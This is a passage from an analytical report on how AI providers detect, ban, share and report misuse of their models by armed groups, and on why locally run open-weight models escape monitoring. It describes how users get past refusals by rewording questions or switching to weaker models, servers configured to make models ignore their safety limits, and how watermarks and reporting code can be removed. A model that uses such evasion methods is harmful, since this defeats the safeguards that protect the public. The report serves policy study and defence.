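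The public evidence shows that the website was a sham, but readers depend heavily on OpenAI's word for the link to Russia, because only OpenAI can see that the people promoting the institute wrote their prompts in Russian. OpenAI could not determine how those people were related to several real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

Outsiders have less to examine in the weapons cases. Anthropic doesn't name the team in Yemen or date its rocket test, so it would be difficult to match the account with reports from the region. In its biological cases, it also withholds the countries and institutions, because the scientists may have meant no harm and exposure could endanger them. That is a decent reason, but people who know the laboratories then can't point out mistakes.

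Even a government may not get to see the underlying conversations. When British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass shooting, the province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A researcher in Maiduguri, who has less legal power than a Canadian province, has little chance of seeing such records.

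### Estimating what nobody found

In principle, two providers could estimate how much misuse occurs with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose provider A finds 40 armed groups using AI models and provider B finds 30, and six groups are on both lists. A has then found six of B's 30 groups, or 20 per cent. If A has also found 20 per cent of all the groups, its 40 groups imply a total of 200:

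40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

Together the providers know of 64 different groups, so if the estimated total of 200 is right, both have missed another 136. The estimate is uncertain even if the method suits the problem, because it depends heavily on the six groups that both providers know of. With five groups in common, the estimated total would be 240, and with seven it would be about 171.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but AI companies share leads. Suppose B found four of the six common groups only because A told it where to look. On its own, B would have found 26 groups, two of them on A's list, and the estimate would have been 40 × 26 ÷ 2, or 520. Sharing leads is good for security, but it makes the method underestimate the number of undetected groups.

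The method also assumes that every group is equally easy to find. A group that writes missile software is easy for both providers to notice, while one that asks about vehicle repairs may escape the notice of both. If there were 800 groups that neither provider could detect, in addition to the 200 they had some chance of finding, both lists would be unchanged.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Many groups may use only one provider's model, in which case the other provider could never find them. The companies also use different names for what they find, so they may not notice that two entries refer to the same group.

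| What really happened | Groups on both lists | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches, all groups equally easy to find | 6 | 200 | 200 |
| A gave B the leads for four of the six | 6 | 200 | About 520 |
| Another 800 groups are invisible to both | 6 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Each provider has 100 groups as users, but only 20 groups use both | 2 or 3 | About 500 | 180 |
| The companies fail to match three of the six | 3 | 400 | 200 |

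Some errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so it isn't a reliable minimum or maximum. Outsiders also couldn't calculate it today, because the companies publish selected cases, not complete lists of the armed groups they have found.

### Interviews, trials and captured laptops

Sources outside the companies have different gaps. Juelich's interviews revealed training sessions and AI units that no provider had publicly described, but she could speak only to people who had survived, left the group and agreed to talk.

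Court records can contain the actual conversations with a chatbot, and a defence lawyer can challenge this evidence. But a case reaches court only after an arrest, and prosecutors include what helps them prove the charge. A supporter in Germany who asked a chatbot about bombs is much more likely to stand trial than an ISWAP technician. Trials are therefore probably better evidence about supporters far from the fighting than about armed groups in the field.

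A captured laptop might show which models its owner used, including any open-weight model that ran on the laptop itself. It might also contain saved answers and the maps or reports the group made from them. But armies capture laptops mainly from groups that lose camps, and they seldom publish what they find. The chat history may also be stored on the provider's servers rather than on the laptop.

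Accounts found on captured devices would make a better second list than another provider's findings, because a raid on a camp doesn't depend on a classifier. If soldiers found 20 accounts on captured laptops and the provider had already banned five, a rough estimate of its detection rate for similar groups would be 25 per cent. The army would have to share the account names, and careless groups might be easier both to raid and to detect. Even so, this method would measure detection more directly than takedown reports do.

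Databases of AI incidents are less useful for counting misuse. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compiles one from news coverage. According to the AI-generated summary of its entry *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics*, chatbots "directly improved" the group's capabilities, a stronger claim than Juelich's interviews can support. Such a database includes only misuse that journalists have reported, so it could not record the misuse described in the interviews until the press covered them.

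### The case for publishing selectively

A takedown report can be valuable even if it is useless for estimating how much misuse occurs, because providers can learn about a weapons programme earlier than anyone else outside it. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered such programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources. By the time investigators have a piece of a missile, somebody has already built and fired it, but Anthropic saw the team in Yemen when they were still writing the software.

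Companies also have good reason to keep some of their methods secret, because the people they are looking for adapt to enforcement. In one of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June, the operators had studied how Facebook enforces its rules and planned to keep backup accounts. Anthropic reports that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. If a provider announced that its classifiers caught 80 per cent of questions about explosives in English but 30 per cent in Hausa, ISWAP's operators would know to ask in Hausa.

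This argument doesn't justify withholding everything. A provider could publish how many accounts it linked to armed groups each year, and how many of those cases began with an outside lead, without revealing how its classifiers work. An auditor who had agreed to keep the details secret could check a sample of the cases. A group whose accounts have stopped working already knows that the provider has banned them.

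### What the law requires companies to report

California has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives them 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

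The definition leaves out nearly everything armed groups are known to have done with AI. Most of it concerns stolen models and models that escape or deceive their developers. The part that could cover misuse applies only to harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control.

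If a commander built a bomb with a chatbot's help and killed 60 people, the developer would not have to report the incident. The death toll would be high enough, but the bomb would be conventional and planted by a human. The developer also would not have to report a plot to make nerve gas that its classifiers had stopped, because no harm would have followed. The duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although the law encourages developers to report incidents with other models.

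*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how a system might combine compulsory and voluntary reports and include near misses. The case of the missile team in Yemen would suit a near-miss report.

The public will not learn much from California's system. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The office will start publishing summaries in 2027, but Johnson (2025) notes that it will anonymise them, so readers won't know which models were involved.

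Companies that sign the EU's code of practice on AI accept broader commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and provide updates every four weeks. They must also look for incidents in press reports and research papers, apparently including work like Juelich's. It is less clear whether a European regulator would count an attack in Nigeria as a serious incident.

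The Canadian lawsuit could create another kind of duty, a duty to warn. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and chose not to tell the police. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) notes that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. In the South Korean legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, 정 (2026) points out that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. If courts took that view, a provider could lower its legal risk by searching less, and its reports would contain fewer cases.

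## What happens after a provider finds misuse by an armed group?

If a provider's investigators conclude that an account belongs to one of ISWAP's AI units, they have several options, which they can combine. Each affects what the unit can do next and how much of that activity the provider can see.

| Response | Effect on the user | What the provider sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Loses one answer | Everything on the account, including attempts to reword the request |
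| Restrict the account or the model | Gets fewer or weaker answers | The account's later activity, if the user stays |
| Keep watching | Keeps the model's help | The most, for as long as the user suspects nothing |
| Ban the account | Loses the account and its stored chats | Nothing new until it recognises the user again |
| Warn other companies | May lose accounts elsewhere | The same as before, plus whatever the other companies report back |
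| Tell a government | May face arrest or attack | The same as before, unless the user takes fright |

### Refusals and restrictions

A refusal leaves the account open, so the provider can record what the user does next. According to HSToday, a former Boko Haram commander said that "boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions". If one of them rewords a refused question five times on the same account, the provider has all five versions and fairly good evidence that he knew the question was prohibited.

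In one of the biological cases in Anthropic's September report, a researcher in a country where the company doesn't offer Claude was planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, exchanging thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. Blocking the work on stronger models limited the help the researcher received, but the conversations continued on the weaker ones, and Anthropic could later read the whole plan.

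This works less well for simple questions. A weak model can probably explain a slipping clutch as well as a strong one can.

OpenAI has announced a milder sanction than a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A user whose account is paused can tell that OpenAI has noticed something, which gives him a reason to open another. If he waits and returns to the same account, OpenAI still has his history.

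### Bans and returns

In May 2026, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relays that carried the platform's traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

From activity after the ban, Anthropic learned that the operator had changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models, and that the chikungunya research had gone further than a grant application. The researchers' documents now described their changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic would have learned none of this if the ban had worked. It does not explain whether it left the new accounts open on purpose or reconstructed the activity later.

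Users with many accounts can resume almost immediately after a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. ISWAP's units had far fewer accounts, but a dozen people need only a few.

When Boko Haram's operators left a risky account without waiting for a ban, the provider would have seen the account go quiet, which could equally have meant that the operator had died or lost his connection.

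Providers can fail to recognise a banned user even outside conflict zones. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. A provider could not rely on this to find accounts belonging to ISWAP's technicians, because their names are not published.

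How much a ban achieves therefore depends on how quickly the provider finds the next account. Suppose a banned user takes *r* days to return, and the provider takes *d* days to find and ban the new account. If this keeps happening, the share of time the user spends without access is:

*r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

If a banned user returns after three days and the provider takes 60 days to find him again, bans keep him off the service about 5 per cent of the time. If the provider takes five days, the figure rises to about 38 per cent. These numbers are invented and leave out users who move to another company, but they suggest that a provider would often gain more from better ways of linking accounts than from banning each one a little sooner.

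### Watching instead

A provider that leaves an account open may learn who else is involved and what they plan to do. The missile engineers in Yemen came back to Claude within hours of their failed rocket test. If Anthropic had banned them the week before, it might not have known about the test.

The objection to leaving an account open is that its users can keep getting help, and the engineers did come back for it. They had also built an offline simulation toolkit by the time Anthropic banned them. They might not have finished it if the ban had come earlier, and waiting longer would have given them time to improve it.

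A provider can reduce this risk by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the rest, though experienced users will notice if the refusals suddenly become stricter. It can also decide in advance when to stop waiting, such as after two weeks or at the first sign of a planned attack. Anthropic already waits in some cases, because it tries to attribute a whole group of relay accounts to an organisation before it acts. Waiting seems sensible when the user is a company copying a model's abilities, but it is much harder to defend when the user is a bomb-maker, because the people put at risk are not the ones who benefit from a more complete investigation.

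### Warning other companies

Former members of Boko Haram's two factions named six chatbots, so one provider's discovery of misuse could help five others. Antonia Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if other companies don't care.

Anthropic shares findings directly with other companies when it sees that someone is using several companies' services. In the dating-app case, it told other AI labs that the operation was also using their models, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their store reviews. It also reports sharing information with other companies about weapons developers who worked across platforms.

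The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, offers a more regular channel. Its main tool is a shared database of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known terrorist videos, images and documents. If one company adds the hash of an execution video, another can recognise a copy without receiving the video. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, that seven companies, including Anthropic, joined that year, and that GIFCT activated its procedure for responding to violent incidents 14 times.

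A hash can match copies of a video, but it cannot match two fighters' questions about how to jump a trench, because they will word them differently. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, points out that the database still concentrates on content and does not cover signs of model misuse. He proposes a dedicated channel, possibly within GIFCT, through which AI companies, social networks and governments would share these signs, including common ways of getting past refusals. Heath tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic as a consultant, and GIFCT's research network published his article, so he writes as an insider. But his criticism of the database fits the accounts of former Boko Haram members, who mostly described questions and answers rather than files.

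Police and terrorism researchers can use Tech Against Terrorism's flagging platform to ask technology companies to review content made by groups such as Islamic State. The platform suits content with a web address, such as a propaganda video, but a researcher who hears about a private conversation with a chatbot has no address to send.

Competing AI companies can share information when they have a strong enough reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been using an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange signs that Chinese companies are trying to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They could in principle exchange the email addresses, payment cards or device details of accounts linked to armed groups in the same way. The developer of DeepSeek, one of the chatbots Boko Haram's members named, would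 be an awkward partner because Anthropic accuses it of this kind of copying.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans the journalist in Maiduguri and sends her details to five others, she may lose access to every major chatbot within a day. She would have to appeal to each company separately, probably without knowing that they were all relying on the same error. A provider that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to review the account, not as proof of misuse.

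### Combining company data with classified intelligence

Intelligence agencies may know things that no AI company can find out, such as the email addresses soldiers found on a captured laptop. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) describes the fusion centre she has proposed for exchanging such information. The centre would have secure premises, cleared staff and its own computers for classified work. It would assess threats, test models against classified information, and give companies a standard way to report suspicious behaviour.

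Under Hersman's proposal, companies could send the centre patterns of suspicious activity, high-risk prompts and replies, and evidence of foreign misuse, but not identifiable user logs. The centre would stay separate from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and regulators could not use its data to punish companies. Her model for the legal oversight is the US National Counterterrorism Center.

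These limits would protect ordinary users, but they would also prevent the centre from doing everything its name suggests. A company could report that somebody was asking about captured weapons and failed ambushes near Lake Chad, but not who it was. Information would probably be more useful if it went from agencies to companies. An agency could pass on an address from a captured laptop, and the company could look it up in its own records without sending the conversations back.

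The plan also faces practical obstacles. Antitrust law makes rivals cautious about pooling information, and export-control law can make it risky for a company to pass on details about sensitive weapons. Hersman suggests mixing anonymised data inside the centre, and she wants legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Only US citizens could get the necessary clearances, which would exclude many people at AI companies. She would also begin with biological threats, so ISWAP's questions about explosives and vehicles would have to wait, although Juelich's interviews suggest that this is how armed groups actually use AI.

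It is unclear how much sharing already goes on. In a March letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect and disrupt terrorists' use of AI. The committee probably would not have needed to ask if there were a well-known system.

### When a company tells the police

OpenAI has explained more than any other provider about when it goes to the police without being asked. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans do not lead to a police report and involve only the company and the user.

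Much of the pressure behind this policy comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026, in which the shooter killed eight people. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the shooter's account before the attack, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. Some employees urged the company to alert the Canadian police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

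In a letter later that month, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users. The letter also described a looser test for referrals. Reviewers used to look for planning, but they can now refer someone who has not mentioned the target, means or timing of an attack if they think the risk is imminent and credible. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

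OpenAI had begun some of these changes several months before the letter, so the shooting did not prompt all of them. Canada's AI minister said that the company would also review cases it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not confirm this.

In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a different group of users, hundreds of people who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer. Some had received step-by-step instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and was not legally required to. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) mentions requests about ricin and about spreading pathogens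 through the air.

OpenAI may have followed its policy by not reporting the user. A person who asks how to make ricin may be a novelist, and the question alone does not show that an attack is close. But suspending the account does not take away instructions the user already has. If the user was dangerous, OpenAI could no longer monitor him and had not alerted anyone else who could investigate.

OpenAI has since become more willing to report users to the police, or at least to disclose that it does. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. It is unclear whether any of the referrals concerned a war. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report could break down the referrals by type and country.

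Anthropic has been less explicit about when it goes to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic voluntarily went to the police, one involving alleged threats against its chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral.

More referrals are not necessarily better. After the shooting, the Canadian legal scholar Michael Geist argued for more transparency from AI companies rather than more reporting to the police (Geist 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding violent thoughts to it, including a few who might have taken its advice to seek help.

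### Which government to tell in a war

OpenAI's April statement discusses mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against officials, all crimes committed where police can intervene. An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" means something different at the front in Ukraine, where thousands of people intend to kill one another on any given day. Nobody would expect an American company to warn Russia about a Ukrainian drone workshop, even though the workshop poses such a risk to Russian soldiers.

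The test also misses much of what an armed group asks. An ISWAP operator who asks why an attack failed is asking about the past, and one who asks about a clutch reveals no target. Both operators may belong to a unit that will attack a village next month, but neither conversation on its own suggests that anything is imminent.

A provider that decides to report misuse has to choose which government to tell. A US company will usually consider the US authorities first, which is simplest when the threat is to Americans. Anthropic informed government authorities about the Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces. Anthropic doesn't name the government, but the United States had the most obvious need to know, and was also at war with Iran that year.

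The government closest to the user may be the most dangerous one to tell about misuse. Mali's intelligence service would be an obvious recipient for a warning about an account there, because the country's army is fighting jihadist groups. But a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for that service, and he removed the warrant check from the part that writes dossiers on phone numbers. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures, and a provider could not control what they did with a name it sent them.

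A provider that reports "terrorists" to any state that asks would in effect be taking that state's side in the war. In Yemen, for example, two rival administrations claim to be the government, and in Syria, fighters whom China regards as terrorists now serve in the national army.

A provider that tells only the US authorities avoids directly choosing a side, but the United States may pass the information to an ally. The provider could ask the authorities not to share the information, or could limit what it sends them. For instance, if a conversation reveals a plan to attack a market, the provider could warn about the market without identifying the account. That might save the people there, but the attacker would be harder to catch.

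#### Naming the wrong person

A provider should be more certain before it names someone to an army than before it bans them, because a person who is wrongly named, unlike a wrongly banned user, may not get the chance to appeal. A simple calculation shows how much more certain the provider should be.

Let *p* be the chance that a user really is a fighter, *b* the benefit of acting against a fighter, and *h* the harm of acting against a civilian. Acting does more good than harm on average only if:

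*p* > *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*)

If wrongly banning someone does a quarter as much harm as correctly banning a member of an armed group does good, the provider should ban a user whose chance of being a member is above 20 per cent. If wrongly naming someone does four times as much harm as correctly naming a member does good, the provider should name a user only when that chance is above 80 per cent. In the earlier invented example, users flagged by two independent signals had about a 90 per cent chance of being members, which is high enough to justify both banning and naming them. When half of the wrongly flagged users also set off the second signal, the chance was 15 per cent, which is too low to justify either.

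Choosing *h* is a moral judgement, and the provider would have to make it about people in a place its staff have probably never visited. Even if the provider is right about the conversation, it may identify the wrong person. For example, the account holder could be a woman who lent her phone to a fighter. A network address could lead soldiers to any of 2,000 people, and the soldiers may not understand how weak this evidence is.

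Anthropic attaches confidence levels to some of its attributions. For example, it had low confidence that a state security contractor was behind the recruitment effort in Syria. Anyone who passes on a suspect's name should include the confidence level, because it is easily left out when an officer copies the name onto a list of suspects.

### Sanctions and material support

US law limits a provider's freedom to keep serving someone it has identified. The State Department designates foreign terrorist organisations under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act. Its list includes Boko Haram, ISWAP and the Houthis, whom it redesignated in March 2025. H.R. 1736, a bill on terrorists' use of generative AI, uses the same definition. Heath notes that the bill would require annual threat assessments from the government but no action from AI developers.

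The main criminal law, section 2339B of title 18 of the US Code, prohibits knowingly giving a designated organisation "material support or resources", which include services, training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. The person giving the support must know that the organisation is designated or engages in terrorism, but need not intend to help with an attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the law could cover even training in resolving disputes peacefully.

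A provider that answers a fighter's questions without knowing who he is does not commit this crime. It faces much greater legal risk once its own investigators have linked the account to ISWAP. It is uncertain how a court would treat a chatbot's replies, but a provider that wanted to keep watching such an account would be wise to get the government's agreement first.

Victims can also sue companies for helping terrorists. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's supporters from services open to everyone. The decision is less reassuring for a provider that found a particular bomb-maker and left his account open than for one with millions of users it has never examined.

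US companies generally may not provide services to people or groups on the Treasury's sanctions lists without an exemption or licence, and the Treasury can fine a company even if it did so unknowingly. A company that holds a sanctioned group's property, which might include a prepaid balance on an AI account, must freeze it and report it within ten business days.

None of these rules creates a general duty to report a fighter's conversations to the police. The material-support law requires financial institutions to report a designated organisation's funds, but an AI provider is not normally a financial institution. The law therefore gives a provider a strong reason to close the account, but not much reason to tell anyone about it.

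The US material-support law may push a provider to stop answering questions it would prefer to answer. The law exempts medicine, but in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had offered to treat al-Qaeda's wounded. A provider that has identified an ISWAP member might therefore have a legal reason to cut him off even when he asks how to treat a gunshot wound.

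## Can anyone observe how open-weight models are used?

A provider can ban an ISWAP unit from its service, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that the unit has already downloaded. Who can observe the unit's use of the model depends on whose computer runs it. If a hosting company runs the model for the unit, that company receives the text and can search it like any other provider. If the unit rents a server and installs the model there, the cloud company knows it has a customer but doesn't normally see the questions. If the unit runs the model on a laptop with no internet connection, only the people present can see how it is used, and the developer has no technical means of finding out.

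### Hosts, routing services and rented servers

If someone in Maiduguri uses an open-weight model through a host's website, the host has the same account data and text that a provider has for its own app. The host can also download a ready-made safety classifier, such as the LlamaGuard models that researchers tested in Burmese, and run it alongside the main model. In principle, the host can do nearly everything Anthropic does to detect misuse of Claude.

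A host has less reason to do so, because a customer who dislikes its rules can get the same model from a competitor. Hosts also compete on privacy. In 2025 Fireworks AI, a large American host, didn't keep prompts or replies for open-weight models unless the customer agreed. OpenRouter, which routes each request to one of many hosts, had a similar default and gave a 1 per cent discount to users who let it keep their prompts. As with zero data retention, a host that keeps no text can screen it as it arrives but can't search it later.

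It is hard to know how many hosts screen text, because none of the takedown reports described earlier came from a company that mainly hosts other developers' models.

Routing services also separate the customer's identity from the text the host sees. The host receives the text from the routing service's account, so if it notices a worrying request, it has to ask the routing service who sent it.

Someone who rents a server gives the cloud company a name, a payment method and a network address. The company can also see which machine the customer chose, how long its processors were busy and how much data went in and out. Processor use alone doesn't show whether the customer was asking a model about ambushes or rendering an animation. A court could order the company to copy the server's disk, but someone would first have to identify the server.

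An armed group has fewer practical ways to run the very largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 gigabytes (GB) of memory even in compressed form, which requires at least 18 data-centre processors with 80 GB each. If each processor cost $3 an hour, the customer would pay about $1,300 a day. For a group with a few dozen questions a week, paying a host for each answer would be much cheaper. Running a smaller model that needs only one processor would look like thousands of other customers' work.

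### A laptop with no connection

When a model runs offline on a laptop, the prompts and answers stay on that laptop, so the provider has no account to ban and no network address to log. The model may still refuse a request, but the refusal alerts nobody. The laptop's owner can also use a version with its safeguards removed, which refused very little in Tech Against Terrorism's tests.

*Silent Brothers*, by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, compares model weights to other software files. People can copy, compress and retrain them, or build them into systems "the releasing lab will never observe". A fighter wouldn't have to download the weights himself, because a colleague in a town with a good connection could copy them onto a memory card, and one card could supply a whole camp.

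Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, can count how often a file is downloaded and log the IP addresses that download it. But someone may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of laptops. Counts may also include repeated downloads by a company's automated systems, even if nobody there uses the model.

Licences give developers even less information about how their models are used. Meta forbids terrorist use of its Llama models and asks people to report violations, while DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what users do. A licence can help a developer sue a company that openly sells a prohibited service, but it doesn't help the developer detect that someone near Lake Chad is breaking the rules.

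#### Could the software report its own use?

A model's weights are a long list of numbers and can't send messages, but the program that runs them can. The instructions on the Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* allow code supplied with the model to run on the user's computer. There is no sign that this code reports anything, but a developer could in principle add a few lines that count requests and send the total back to the developer.

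Users could delete the reporting code, run the weights with a different program, or stay offline. Those who left the code in place would mostly be people who weren't misusing the model. Some of them, such as the journalist in Maiduguri, would have chosen a local model to keep their work private. The code could put her in danger while failing to detect the fighters.

### Scanning for exposed servers

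The best count of privately run models comes from servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from that computer, but the owner can change a setting to accept them from other machines, often without a password.

SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps computers connected to the internet, looked for such servers over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. Far fewer were available at any one time, since 36 per cent appeared in only one observation. The 13 per cent that appeared more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations.

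A little over 30 per cent of the exposed servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). The other leading countries were the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Nigeria, Yemen and Ukraine are not on that list, but their absence is weak evidence about how many people there run their own models. In any country, the scan misses people who keep Ollama's default setting. It also misses many of the rest because of carrier-grade NAT, which normally prevents an outsider from starting a connection to a particular phone or laptop behind a shared address. A Nigerian who had left Ollama open to the internet on a mobile connection would probably not have been counted.

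The researchers could see how exposed servers were set up, but they did not read users' conversations. The most common models belonged to the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. More than 48 per cent of the servers had tools that let the model take actions such as running code. At least 201 servers, or about one in 870, had a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. This is probably an undercount, because the researchers could read the instructions only on servers that disclosed them. The owners of these servers might have included criminals, novelists and people who did not want the model to refuse their requests.

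Even finding the owners was difficult. The researchers could not classify the network behind 16 or 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. Many others were on home broadband, where a security team has no contract with the owner and may have no way to reach them.

Strangers can use an exposed server, which also makes it harder to identify who is using the model. If an armed group sent its questions to an open server in a German dental practice, any logs would be on the practice's computer, and someone who hasn't noticed that a server is open is unlikely to check them. Anthropic reports that criminals already attack poorly protected installations of LiteLLM, a program that connects users to many different models, so this kind of unauthorized use is plausible. SentinelLABS describes it as a risk but gives no example of an armed group doing it.

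### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In one well-known method, before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, because there is usually a suitable green token. Someone with the secret key can recreate each division and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

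Ordinary text contains about half green words. If *G* of a text's *T* words are green, the detector calculates:

*z* = (*G* − *T* ÷ 2) ÷ √(*T* ÷ 4)

For a 200-word text with 140 green words, *z* is about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million ordinary texts would score that high, so the score is strong evidence that the watermarked model wrote the text.

If someone rewrites the text and removes half of the surplus, leaving 120 green words, the score falls to about 2.8. Ordinary text reaches that score about once in 430 times. A score that low would be useless for searching millions of messages, because nearly all the matches would be false. A longer text can compensate. If 480 of 800 words are green, the proportion is still 60 per cent, but the score is back to 5.7.

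In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) asked people to rewrite watermarked text thoroughly. A detector set to allow one false alarm in 100,000 could still recognise the text, but it needed to see about 800 tokens on average. A propaganda article might be that long, but a social media comment seldom is.

Open-weight models are harder to watermark because the watermark comes from the software that chooses each word, and anyone who runs the model can use software that leaves it out. To prevent this, a developer would have to train the watermark into the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained this way, but they lost the watermark after further training on normal text. People often retrain open-weight models for harmless reasons, such as improving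 a model's Hausa, so this kind of watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

Even a perfect watermark helps only if an investigator sees the text. Propagandists publish what they generate, but a fighter who asks how to jump a trench on a motorcycle has no reason to publish the answer. The watermark would also identify the model but not the user, because every copy of the same weights would produce it. Developers could give each customer a slightly different watermark, but this would hardly work for a file that anyone can download anonymously and pass on.

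A model fingerprint is instead used to recognise a model by how it answers. A developer can train a model to give an odd reply to a secret question, then put that question to a service it suspects of running the model. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method when they compared relays' answers with those of known models. Fingerprinting can show that a host is using a particular model, perhaps in breach of its licence. But it requires investigators to send questions to the model, which they cannot do when an armed group runs it on a laptop in a remote area.

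If soldiers capture the laptop, they can identify the exact model version by comparing its file with published copies, without needing to ask the model a specially designed question. They can also read any saved chats. Neither is possible if encryption software like that on ISWAP's laptops has locked the disk. The capture also comes too late to prevent anything the owner has already used the model for.

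### What fits on a laptop

The memory needed for a model's weights follows from two numbers:

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory, which is all that many ordinary laptops have. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 4 GB, with some loss of accuracy. A laptop with 16 GB can then run the model fairly comfortably, since the conversation and other programs need only a few more gigabytes. SentinelLABS found that 4-bit versions made up 72 per cent of the compressed and uncompressed formats on exposed servers, and that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size.

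A model running on a laptop would be slower than a commercial chatbot but usable. The laptop has to read the model's whole 4 GB for each token it writes. If its memory can deliver 60 GB a second, which is ordinary for a recent laptop, it can write at most 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. At that speed, an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take 27 seconds. If the laptop drew 40 watts, the answer would use about 0.3 watt-hours, so a 60 watt-hour battery could in theory produce around 200 answers. The JAS unit that worked in a solar-powered room could easily have recharged it.

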